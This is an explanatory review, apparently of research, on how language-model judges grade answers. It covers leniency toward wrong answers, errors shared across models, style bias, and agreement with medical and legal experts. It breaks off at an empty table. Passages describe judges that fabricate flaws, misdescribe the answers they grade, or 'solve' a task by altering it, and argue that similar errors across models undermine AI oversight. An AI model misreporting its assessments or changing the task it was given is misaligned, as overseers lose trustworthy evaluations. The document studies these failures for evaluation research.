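Rearranging Theorem 1 shows that the classification error is at most half the sum of the generation error, k/K and δ. A calibrated base model that gets 5% of birthdays wrong can therefore misclassify at most about 2.8% of the mixture. More generally, a calibrated model that rarely generates errors must be a good classifier, at least of the kind the theorem defines.

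The converse is false, because a model can hallucinate often and still be an almost perfect Is-It-Valid classifier. Suppose that for every person, a model splits its probability evenly between the true birthday and one wrong date, perhaps a namesake's birthday. It will give the wrong date half the time. But the threshold rule accepts these two dates and rejects the other 363, and a randomly chosen wrong date is the one it accepts only once in 364 times. The classification error is about 0.14%, and δ is zero.

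The rule would be a bad judge, though. A judge has to grade the answers that candidates actually give, and a candidate trained on similar text might well give the namesake's birthday too, which the rule would always accept. If half of the candidates' answers were the true date and half were the namesake's, the rule would accept them all and be right only 50% of the time. The errors that matter in grading are often persuasive, like the answer about the twelve-month limit, whereas the random errors in the theorem are mostly easy to reject.

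The threshold rule also differs from a prompted judge because it uses only the probability that the model gives to an exact wording. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that when a question has many correct responses, they compete for the generator's probability. A correct answer about Abigail's lease can be written in thousands of ways, each with a tiny probability, so a low probability is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. A prompted judge can avoid this problem because it can assess what the answer means, and it may also use information in the candidate's explanation.

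The two can even fail in opposite directions. The threshold rule in the 60/40 example rejected every date for people whose birthdays the model had not learned, whereas the invented judge passes 80% of the answers to questions it cannot answer.

Judges are also nearly always post-trained, and the theorem gives a useful guarantee only where δ is small. Post-training can weaken the calibration that pretraining encourages, and it can teach a model to say "I don't know". In OpenAI's summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They say hallucinations persist after post-training largely because tests reward guessing.

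The theorem therefore supports the idea of a common cause. If nothing in training distinguishes a true birthday from a false one, a base model will tend to misstate the birthday and will be unable to recognise the true one. The theorem does not prove that a prompted judge will fail on the same questions, or that judging is easier than answering. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) assumes that judging is easier, on the grounds that most people believe P ≠ NP, the unproven conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. That conjecture concerns computation, so it gives no reason to expect that a model will recognise a birthday it cannot recall.

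### The same model as candidate and judge

Experiments can test whether prompted judges fail where they would hallucinate. The simplest is to ask a model a question and then ask the same model whether its answer is correct. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) calls the model consistent if it approves its own answer. A model that approved every answer would get a perfect score. The study uses this measure only as a starting point, then adds randomness to one of the two tasks to correct the measure's faults.

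A consistent model can still be inaccurate. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* describes a consistent model as one that generates only responses from a set it treats as valid and approves exactly the responses in that set. If the set contains a falsehood, the model can generate it and will then approve it. The paper relies on the intuition that improving consistency will also improve accuracy. This may often be right, but a judge could also become more consistent by approving more of its own mistakes.

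Real models are only partly consistent. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that models understand less than one would expect from people who could produce work of the same quality. It suggested testing this by having a model pick the right answer from a set and by asking it questions about its own output. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to grading. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and graded other models' answers to them without a reference answer. Vicuna-13b, a weaker open model, only answered the questions. The researchers checked the answers themselves.

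GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly and gave the right verdict on 80% of the other models' answers. The figures were 79% and 62% for GPT-3.5, and 66% and 70% for PaLM-2. Oh and colleagues conclude that models are often worse at grading than at answering, but these percentages are hard to compare because a judge that marked every answer correct would be right about 88% of the time on GPT-4's answers and 46% on Vicuna's. Most of the shortfall in grading came from Vicuna's answers, which GPT-3.5 judged correctly only 33% of the time.

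The study's counts are more informative when split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Correct answers passed, judge's own answer right | Correct answers passed, judge's own answer wrong | Wrong answers passed, judge's own answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 86% | 73% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 78% | 20% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 89% | 84% |

A judge that only compared each answer with its own would score 100%, 0% and 0%. None of the three judges came close to this. GPT-4 passed correct answers about equally often whether or not it had answered the question correctly itself, although the second figure is based on only 45 answers. Even on questions they had answered correctly, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 passed most of the wrong answers.

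Oh and colleagues call it unfaithful for a judge to pass a correct answer to a question that it got wrong, because the verdict does not follow from the judge's own knowledge. That label seems too strong for GPT-4. It rejected most wrong answers when it could answer the question itself, so it may have recognised some correct answers that it had failed to recall. PaLM-2 passed nearly everything, so its 89% is better explained by leniency. No figure is given for how many wrong answers the judges passed on questions they had also got wrong, which would show directly how much a judge's lack of knowledge affects its verdicts.

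The judges usually marked their own correct answers as correct. PaLM-2 failed to do so for about 4% of its correct answers, GPT-4 for about 8% and GPT-3.5 for 18%. All three models date from 2023, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the results show that a prompted judge relies only partly on its own answer, so its verdicts can't be predicted exactly from its hallucinations.

### Errors that models share

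A judge usually grades other models, so it also matters whether different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, which had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

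Using a judge from another company only slightly reduces this agreement on wrong answers. With other features held constant, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. The more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched.

The overlap can be even higher in a specialist field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often involving one attractive wrong option.

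These figures concern answering, but models also share errors when they judge. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. At that level of correlation, the ten judges together provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

Some of these shared errors may be correct answers marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer, and the researchers will count it as a shared mistake. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so faulty keys would account for a larger share of their apparent ones. This might explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

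*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) raises a similar possibility about judges that apply written criteria. It examined 84 cases in which another type of automated judge was confident but wrong according to the human labels. Three language-model judges repeated those errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so. One explanation the paper considers is that the criteria clearly supported one verdict and the human label departed from it. This is less of a worry for factual questions with well-checked answers, but a high rate of shared errors is a good reason to check the labels as well as the judges.

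### Why a judge accepts a falsehood it would have produced

A judge can be wrong about a fact because it has no stored answer or because its stored answer is false, and these affect its verdicts differently. The model that gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday probably had no stored answer. If it had to judge another wrong date, its own guess would probably not match, and it would have no good reason to accept or reject the date.

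A model that has stored a false answer gives that answer each time. When it judges a candidate with the same false answer, the agreement looks like confirmation. The threshold rule in Theorem 1 has the same weakness, since it accepts every response above the threshold, including any falsehood that the model is likely to produce.

Models may learn the same false answers because they train on much of the same text. Kalai and colleagues note that large training collections contain many factual errors and that models reproduce them. Their theorems assume that the training text is entirely true, so shared falsehoods add to the problem they prove. Models could also make the same mistake independently. For example, it is easy to apply the twelve-month limit to the wrong exemption, and a judge that did so would accept the wrong answer about Abigail's lease.

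*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated such a judge by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for grading the others. To see how this distorts scores, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a candidate answers 70, with both correct on 65 and both wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 15, or 60%, the judge passes 9 wrong answers. It also fails the candidate's 5 correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. The candidate therefore scores 65 + 9 = 74 instead of 70. If they had chosen the same wrong option on only 5 of the 15, or a third, the two kinds of mistake would have cancelled out.

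On the 20 questions that this judge gets wrong, it passes 9 of the 15 wrong answers and none of the 5 correct ones, which is worse than guessing. In the simulation, candidates more accurate than the judge scored too low, because the judge could not pass a correct answer to a question it had got wrong itself.

Prompted judges follow their own answers less strictly, as the TriviaQA results show, but they still favour candidates that make mistakes similar to their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions without reference answers. They also had the models answer the same questions as multiple choice, and used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

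Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so the similarity measure has to correct for this. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with chance agreement defined as the agreement expected between two independent models with the same accuracies. For two models that are each right on 70% of ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.70 × 0.70 for the right answers plus 0.30 × 0.30 / 9 for matching wrong ones, or 0.50. If they choose the same option on 70% of the questions, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4. The full version uses the probabilities the models give each option instead of a single choice.

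Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to candidates that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Candidate quality explains part of this correlation, because better candidates also tend to be more similar to good judges. After controlling for the candidates' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

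We would expect this if judges accept falsehoods they would have produced themselves, but it does not prove that they do. Models that give similar answers may also write in a similar style, which could itself raise their scores. Goel and colleagues say that a causal test would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which they leave as an open problem. They also report only average scores, which do not show how many of the additional passes went to wrong answers that the judge would also have given.

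In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even between models from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A more capable judge will make fewer mistakes, but if the trend has continued since 2025, the models it grades will be more likely to share them.

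## How missing knowledge shows in a judge's verdicts and reasons

An auditor has to infer what a judge knows from its verdicts and written reasons. For the verdicts, it helps to compare the share of correct answers that the judge passes with the share of wrong answers that it passes. On the questions that the invented judge cannot answer, both shares are 80%, so the gap is zero. A judge that passed only 20% of each would be much stricter but would know just as little.

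### Wrong answers that pass

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that, without a reference answer, they tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings. The changes generally agreed with human labels on a subset of the answers, which suggests that the judges were correcting errors and not just deferring to whatever reference they received.

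Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, give detailed figures for research on perovskite solar cells. They computed the answers to 755 questions from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so the correct answers did not depend on a grader's opinion. A small model, Qwen3-14B, answered each question in six ways: from memory, with four kinds of text search, and with text search plus database queries. Only 20.4% of its 4,530 answers were right. Three judges each graded the answers twice, once with the computed answer and the permitted margin of error, and once with only the question and Qwen3-14B's answer.

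| Judge | Correct passed, with key | Wrong passed, with key | Correct passed, no key | Wrong passed, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.7% | 0.1% | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.4% | 10.3% | 58.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.7% | 17.0% | 77.6% | 58.0% |

Without the key, the two small judges passed about half of the wrong answers, and their gaps shrank to 13 and 20 points. They did worst on the answers from memory, of which only 4.2% were correct. Qwen3-14B passed 68% of the wrong ones and Qwen3-8B passed 91%, and both ranked answering from memory as the best of the six methods. Self-preference may have contributed to Qwen3-14B's verdicts, since it had written the answers, but Qwen3-8B had not written them and was even more lenient.

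Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of 2026, more often made the opposite mistake, rejecting 31% of the correct answers. It was lenient mainly towards answers that drew on database queries, passing 46.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 6% to 11% of the wrong answers that relied on text search alone. As a result, it put the accuracy of the database method at 66.4% when the true figure was 52.6%. Han and colleagues think that errors in such structured, computed statements are hard to detect. The grading procedure may also have contributed, because most batches held answers from a single method and Opus could have graded more leniently when a batch was generally good.

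A judge that does not know a paper can miss a wrong answer about it. For example, the paper may report one efficiency for its best solar cell, another for an untreated control and a third for a different design. If the candidate gives 16.5% as the best cell's efficiency, the judge cannot tell from the answer whether that figure belongs to the control. On questions about a single paper, Opus passed 35% of the wrong answers when it had no answer key.

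Other questions in the set ask for figures that no model is likely to have memorised, such as a median across hundreds of papers. The study therefore shows how judges behave when they cannot know the answer, but not how often this happens in ordinary specialist work.

Ignorance alone does not explain leniency. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference as one that solves the question again and compares the candidate's answer with its own. Suppose the question has k possible answers, the judge finds the right one with probability c, and its mistakes fall evenly on the others. If it passes only answers that match its own, then:

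share of correct answers passed = c

share of wrong answers passed = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

With four options, a judge that is right 70% of the time accepts a correct answer 70% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. A judge that can only guess accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, 25% of the time. In free text, where there are very many possible answers, a judge with no idea of the answer would reject nearly everything.

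Real judges that pass half of the wrong answers must be doing something else. They most likely pass an answer when they find no fault in it, and a judge that knows little finds few faults. They may do this on everyday questions too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 judges, rating answers to 5,000 general prompts without a reference, gave scores clustered near the top of the scale, which it attributes to most answers looking good on their own. A high pass rate is therefore a reason to check a judge, but it does not prove that the judge lacks knowledge.

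### Errors that the judge invents

A judge can hallucinate while it explains its verdict. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found reports of judges that misdescribed the answer they were grading, fabricated flaws in it, or changed the task. Their example of a changed task comes from a 2024 study of clinical trial design by Corey Curran and colleagues. A prototype judge built on GPT-4o had to grade matching problems and "solved" some of them by altering them.

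A judge could make all of these errors on the question about Abigail's lease. It might mark the experts' answer as missing the accrued expense, although the answer includes the $4,875. It might criticize that answer on the false premise that the standard requires a discount rate for every lease. Or it might check the wrong answer's depreciation and interest calculations without checking whether the exemption is available.

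Some of these errors are easier for an auditor to catch than others. Anyone can see from the answer that it includes the accrued expense, and from the question that the judge graded something else. Recognizing the false claim about discount rates takes an accountant or a copy of the standard. A non-specialist who checks a sample of verdicts will find some of the errors but will probably miss those that depend on specialist knowledge.

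In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a human examiner complained that a candidate's Thai bar examination essay did not set out the good-faith exception in Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. One of the language-model judges acknowledged that the essay did not name the section but wrote that "the good-faith reasoning is present". This kind of claim is worth checking, and a reader who has the essay can find out which description is accurate.

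The healthcare review gives no figure for how often judges invent things. One likely source of these inventions is the judge's own mistaken solution, which can easily lead it to report a flaw that isn't there. But some of Krumdick and colleagues' judges misdescribed text that was in their prompts, and a judge can make that mistake without lacking any knowledge of the subject. An invented description of a text is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge than an invented rule.

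Judges also misread cases in ways that favour the candidate. Li and colleagues cite research on assigning diagnosis codes in which judges confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled conditions from the patient's past, which made the coding models look better than they were.

### Correct answers that the judge rejects

Specialists routinely draw conclusions that their source does not state, and a judge may treat these as hallucinations. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) studied this in clinical notes that a language model wrote from 100 doctor-patient conversations. The first judge marked 35.2% of the claims as hallucinated on average, while human annotators marked 10.4%.

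In one of the paper's examples, a patient describes burning pain in the upper abdomen that comes after meals and wakes him at night, and says he has taken ibuprofen daily without food for six months. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer disease", but it is a reasonable working diagnosis and belongs in the note. A judge that looks for that phrase in the transcript will flag it. A judge that does not know that Glucophage is a brand of metformin will also flag a note that uses one name when the patient used the other.

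The first judge's instructions, rather than missing medical knowledge, explain much of the difference. The prompt told it to mark anything "not directly stated in the conversation" as hallucinated, so a doctor following it would have flagged the ulcer too. The researchers then rewrote the prompt to allow reasonable inference, had the judge check each claim against all of the note's source facts, and gave it entries from medical terminology and drug databases. The rate fell to 9.1%, but because they made these changes together, the result does not show how much the added knowledge contributed.

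Similar averages also don't prove that the new judge and the annotators flagged the same claims. A judge could reach 9.1% by missing some fabrications and still flagging some valid inferences. Augnito Research sells clinical documentation software, so it has an interest in a lower hallucination rate, but that doesn't make the criticism of literal grading wrong.

A judge can wrongly reject correct answers even when it has the official answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes using the official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that human raters called correct and passed only 3% of those they called wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the official answer. The judge was applying a stricter standard than the raters, so more legal knowledge would probably not have changed its verdicts.

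A judge may also reject a correct answer because the rule it learned has changed. The current lease standard, IFRS 16, replaced IAS 17 in 2019. Under IAS 17, companies spread the cost of most ordinary rentals evenly over the lease and recorded no asset. A judge that had learned only the old rule would reject a correct answer that put a five-year office lease on the balance sheet. It would accept the experts' answer about Abigail's telephones, but for the wrong reason, so an audit that used only that question would not detect the problem.

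Li and colleagues warn that a medical judge may keep applying outdated criteria as guidelines and treatments change. Only six of the 134 studies in their review gave the judge retrieved documents. *Judging Against the Reference* supports this concern by documenting judges that disregard a supplied reference when it conflicts with their stored knowledge. Neither paper measures how often judges apply an outdated rule. An auditor can test for this error with pairs of answers, one that was correct before a known rule change and one that is correct now.

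### Style as a fallback

When a judge cannot check the substance of an answer, it can still rely on the wording, layout and tone. According to the healthcare review, judges reward fluent answers that contain factual errors, mistake clear organisation for completeness, and take an assertive tone as a sign of professional credibility.

Such cues have some value, since careful writers are often careful about facts too, and a sloppy answer is more likely to be wrong. But a language model can produce good style much more easily than correct accounting, so these cues are least useful with strong candidates.

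Researchers test for this by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes. The University of Notre Dame's *Can We Trust AI to Judge?* describes CALM, a framework that covers 12 such biases. The researchers found that adding emotional language or fake sources to answers sometimes changed the verdicts of even the most advanced judges they tested.

With the invented sources, missing knowledge makes a bias worse. A judge without a search tool may have no way to tell a real citation from a fake one in an obscure field. When it can't, the sensible rule of trusting citations fails. A judge with knowledge of the literature could follow the same rule and still reject the fake.

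Researchers often worried that earlier judges favored longer answers, but recent evidence suggests that this bias is now weaker. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a preference for longer answers of under 0.011 across the judges it tested, using one pairwise grading prompt. The result may not hold for other prompts, or for questions the judges cannot answer, where they may rely more on length. The same study found severe position bias in two judges that companies already use, so weak length bias does not rule out other biases.

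### Why a confident explanation is weak evidence

A language model can explain a verdict clearly and in the right technical language whether or not it knows the subject, for the same reason that it can write a plausible false answer. For example, training on accounting texts teaches a model how accountants write, which is enough for it to produce an explanation that sounds like an accountant's. Many people would trust a verdict more if it came with such an explanation.

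A judge's explanation may also include the decisive fact without that fact affecting the grade. Three judges, including GPT-5.4 Pro, gave the Thai essay 5.5, 6.0 and 5.5. All three pointed out that it did not cite Section 1023/1. One called the section decisive and still placed the essay in the band for a correct conclusion with acceptable reasoning. The examiner who complained about the same omission gave the essay 1.0. An auditor who read only the explanations, which were well informed on this point, would not have expected such a disagreement.

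However, the examiner was not necessarily right, since two other examiners gave the essay 7.0 and 8.0. The three human scores average 5.3, which is close to the judges' scores but not to any examiner's. A fluent explanation for a middling score can hide deep disagreement among experts about how much an omission should lower the score.

Consistency is no better as a sign of knowledge, because a judge can apply a false belief as consistently as a true one. Han and colleagues had Opus grade 300 answers a second time without the key. It repeated 97.3% of its verdicts, but its kappa against the computed answers in that condition was only 0.56.

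Agreement among several judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria, the three judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated another system's errors about twice as often as expected by chance. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that judges often agree because they rely on the same surface features, such as formatting. If so, a second model's agreement may only show that the answer is well presented.

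A judge's explanation is most useful when it makes a specific claim that a person can check. If the judge writes that "the low-value exemption has no limit on the length of the lease," an auditor can look up whether that is true. A vague reason such as "the accounting treatment is appropriate" could accompany any verdict.

### Telling ignorance from bias

Bias here means a tendency that shifts verdicts regardless of what the judge knows, such as favouring the first answer or giving high marks, so it appears on easy questions too. Missing knowledge should cause errors mostly on questions that the judge cannot answer.

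The simplest comparison is to split the questions by whether the judge's own answer is right, as Krumdick and colleagues did, and then calculate the gap for each group. For the invented judge, the gap is 62 points on the questions it can answer and zero on the rest. A judge that was merely lenient would have a similar gap in both groups. An auditor can also run the style tests on each group. If a fake citation changes verdicts even on questions the judge answers correctly, the judge has a bias. If it changes verdicts only on the other questions, the judge is probably using the citation as a substitute for knowledge.

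Hard questions may differ from easy ones in other ways, so a better test is to give the judge the missing facts and see whether its verdicts improve. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports such a test on 500 pairs. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 without help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. The knowledge alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement that the reference answer did. This partly separates missing facts from mistakes in the working, which Krumdick and colleagues' experiment could not do. According to the paper, part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

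Bias is usually easier to correct. Li and colleagues mention a system called ExaminerGPT, which marked medical students leniently until it was instructed to be stricter. If a judge gives scores, a statistical adjustment can also correct its bias. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared a cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a stronger one, fitting a correction on 600 items and testing it on another 600. For helpfulness, the cheap judge's scores followed the stronger judge's closely (a correlation of 0.81) but were slightly too high, and the correction removed this bias. For verbosity, the cheap judge's scores were almost uninformative, and the best correction gave them almost no weight. The paper explains that calibration "cannot create resolution it never had". The stronger judge was also a language model, so the comparison would not reveal anything that both judges failed to understand.

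Stricter instructions can also raise a judge's agreement with experts when it lacks the knowledge to assess the answers. The invented judge agrees with the experts on 42.5% of the 40 answers that it cannot assess. If a new prompt made it pass only 20% of both the correct and the wrong answers, it would agree with the experts on 3 of the 15 correct answers and 20 of the 25 wrong ones, or 57.5% of the total. Agreement would rise by 15 points, although the judge still could not tell correct answers from wrong ones.

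## How judges compare with experts in medicine, law and other fields

If judges fail because they lack knowledge, they should agree less often with specialists than with ordinary users. Studies in several fields have found low agreement with specialists, but a judge with all the relevant knowledge could also disagree with them. Specialists disagree with one another, so some of their disagreement with judges is noise. They may also care about something the judge ignores, such as brevity, or follow local practice that differs from the textbooks.

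### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose between an answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5 for each of 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten registered dietitians judged the same pairs of answers about diet, and ten clinical psychologists judged those about mental health, as did ten lay users for each field.

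| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| Judge with experts | 64% | 60% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| Judge with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| Judge told to act as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

The judge agreed more often with lay users than with experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers tune models mainly on lay people's preferences. But with only 25 questions, the difference between 80% and 64% is four questions.

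It is also unclear how much of the judge's disagreement with the dietitians was noise, because that depends on where the dietitians disagreed with one another. They may have been unanimous on half of the questions and evenly split on the rest. Two dietitians would then agree 75% of the time, and a perfect judge could do no better, so noise would account for 25 of the judge's 36 points of disagreement. Alternatively, each dietitian may have had about an 85% chance of picking the profession's preferred answer on every question, in which case two of them would also agree about 75% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A perfect judge would then agree with a single dietitian 85% of the time and with the majority of ten almost always, so noise would account for at most 15 points.

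The judge and the experts also compared the answers on particular qualities, with about ten questions for each. In mental health, the judge and the psychologists agreed 80% of the time on which answer was more accurate, but only 60% on which was better overall. Different standards probably explain much of the disagreement. The psychologists liked short answers that would not overwhelm a client, while GPT-4 often treated more detail as greater clarity.

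In dietetics, the judge and the dietitians agreed on accuracy only 56% of the time, which more strongly suggests that the judge lacked knowledge. The dietitians objected to misleading claims about carbohydrates and to advice that played down the dangers of a ketogenic diet for someone with diabetes. The judge often overlooked such problems. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that fad diets and changing guidelines have given models conflicting information about nutrition.

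### Whether an expert persona helps

Some users try to improve a judge by telling it to act as an expert. Szymanski and colleagues tested this in both fields, and it raised agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points in each, or one question out of 25.

With the persona, agreement rose on some qualities and fell on others. Agreement on accuracy rose from 56% to 67% in dietetics and stayed at 80% in mental health. Agreement on clarity in mental health fell from 70% to 40%, perhaps because the persona made the judge prefer more technical answers. Each figure is based on about ten questions, so even the largest change could be due to chance.

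A persona gives the judge no new facts, so there is little reason to expect it to fix errors caused by missing knowledge. It can change what the judge looks for, but not necessarily to what real experts look for.

### Local practice and language in Rwanda

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) tested five language-model judges on answers to medical questions asked by community health workers in Rwanda. Language models wrote most of the answers, and local clinicians wrote the rest. The sample had 524 question-answer pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. Six Rwandan general practitioners scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, possible harm and understanding of the local context. The judges received the same criteria and four examples of human scores, but no reference answers.

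A judge matched the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude Opus 4.1 matched them on four criteria, the medical model MedGemma on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini 2.5 Pro on one and the open model GPT-OSS on none. Gemini was too lenient on eight criteria and GPT-5 too harsh on eight. The best weighted combination of judges matched them on five, but the researchers chose the weights to fit the same clinicians' scores, so it might do worse on new answers.

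Matching in this sense is a low bar because, as with the clinical notes, judges and clinicians can give similar scores on average and still disagree about individual answers. Williams and colleagues compared scores answer by answer, using a version of kappa that counts large differences more heavily than small ones. The average kappa was only 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges.

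Noise among the clinicians does not seem to explain the 0.22. If clinicians and judges were both measuring the same quality imperfectly, the agreement between a clinician and a judge should be roughly the geometric mean of the other two figures:

√(0.32 × 0.53) ≈ 0.41

The actual figure is about half of that. Kendall's tau-b, which considers only how raters rank the answers, shows a similar gap (0.24, where this reasoning predicts 0.43), so general harshness or leniency is not the main reason either. The judges therefore seem to share a view of quality that differs from the clinicians'.

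A weakness of this calculation is that the clinicians first scored alone and then discussed any scores more than one point apart, which probably raised their agreement. Noise could explain the whole gap in the rankings if their agreement would have been only about 0.11 without discussion, instead of 0.37.

The judges and the clinicians disagreed most clearly about demographic bias. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score on this criterion, while the clinicians saw bias in some of them. The judges may have applied a narrower definition of bias. They may also have lacked the knowledge of Rwandan society needed to notice it, but a general lack of knowledge about Rwanda does not fully explain the scores, because the judges did not fail in the same way on the criterion for local context.

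The models and clinicians also had different preferences. An answer one standard deviation longer than average had 3.4 times the odds of a higher score from Gemini and 2.6 times from Claude, but only 1.2 times from the clinicians. Length bias can evidently still be strong when current judges score single answers. The clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians, which had 2.65 times the odds of a higher score from them. Williams and colleagues call this a bias, although those answers may also have suited local conditions better.

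Most judges' scores were further from the clinicians' scores in Kinyarwanda. The gap in average scores grew by 0.24 points for MedGemma, which became more lenient, and by 0.12 for GPT-5, which became harsher. It grew by 0.05 for Claude and by an uncertain 0.10 for Gemini, and it shrank by 0.13 for GPT-OSS. A simple average of the five judges barely changed, because some became harsher and others more lenient. The judges scored different sets of answers in the two languages, and some of the Kinyarwanda text was machine-translated, so language may not explain all of these differences.

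### Judges that see the experts' answer

Some of the same models did much better on South African hospital cases when they had the experts' diagnosis to grade against. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for each of 300 cases. The specialists then scored 330 other diagnoses of those cases, 300 by language models and 30 by ward doctors, on four scales from 1 to 5.

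Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored the same diagnoses, and the researchers averaged their scores. A second panel of specialists re-scored 30 of the diagnoses. The models and the second panel saw the first panel's diagnosis and reasoning, but not the full case.

The judges gave lower scores than the first panel but ranked the diagnoses in a similar order. On the 30 diagnoses that both panels scored, the judges' ranking was closer to the first panel's than the second panel's was. After the researchers corrected the judges' scores for strictness, the judges did at least as well as the second panel on every measure of agreement.

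The judges also seemed less likely to miss a dangerous diagnosis. Among the diagnoses that the first panel considered risky for the patient, the judges' average score was at least three points too favourable in 4.2% of cases, compared with 16.7% for the second panel. The second figure is very uncertain, however, because it reflects at most two errors. At least one evaluator made this error on nine diagnoses, and the second panel had scored only two of those.

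The nine cases help explain why judges and experts disagree. In one, the first panel marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis, which it had included. In another, the judges had not been told the patient's age, which the risk depended on. Neither case shows that the judges lacked medical knowledge.

The contrast with Rwanda suggests that the reference mattered, but the tasks also differed. Comparing one diagnosis with another is narrower than scoring advice on 11 general criteria. Williams and colleagues make a related comparison with HealthBench, whose developers reported that GPT-4.1 matched doctors on all 34 criteria they tested. HealthBench gives the judge specific criteria for each conversation, which can spell out what a good answer contains, such as a particular medicine and dose.

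Judges have also come close to experts in grading summaries of clinical records. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.818, where 1 would be perfect agreement, between human evaluators and the judge o3-mini, which used an established scoring guide for such summaries. A grader can check most of a summary against the original record, so the task probably depends less on stored knowledge than grading medical advice does. According to *LLM judges align with clinicians on clinical summaries*, which covers the published version of the research, a system of several cooperating judges did no better than the best single judge.

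Evidence from mathematics is consistent with the earlier result in finance, where a correct reference helped more than a better judge. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites work in which strong models reached expert-level agreement when given reference solutions and marking schemes. The paper itself finds that a judge with a reference does not need to be a strong model to grade proofs as pass or fail.

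### When the experts' answer is not enough

GPT-4o gave high marks to work that examiners failed in a Polish legal exam, even though it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models sit the 2025 qualifying exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model drafted a judgment for the written part, and both the official committee and GPT-4o graded the drafts. The pass mark was 50.

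| Draft written by | Legal provisions, committee (of 30) | Legal provisions, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, committee (of 100) | Total, GPT-4o (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
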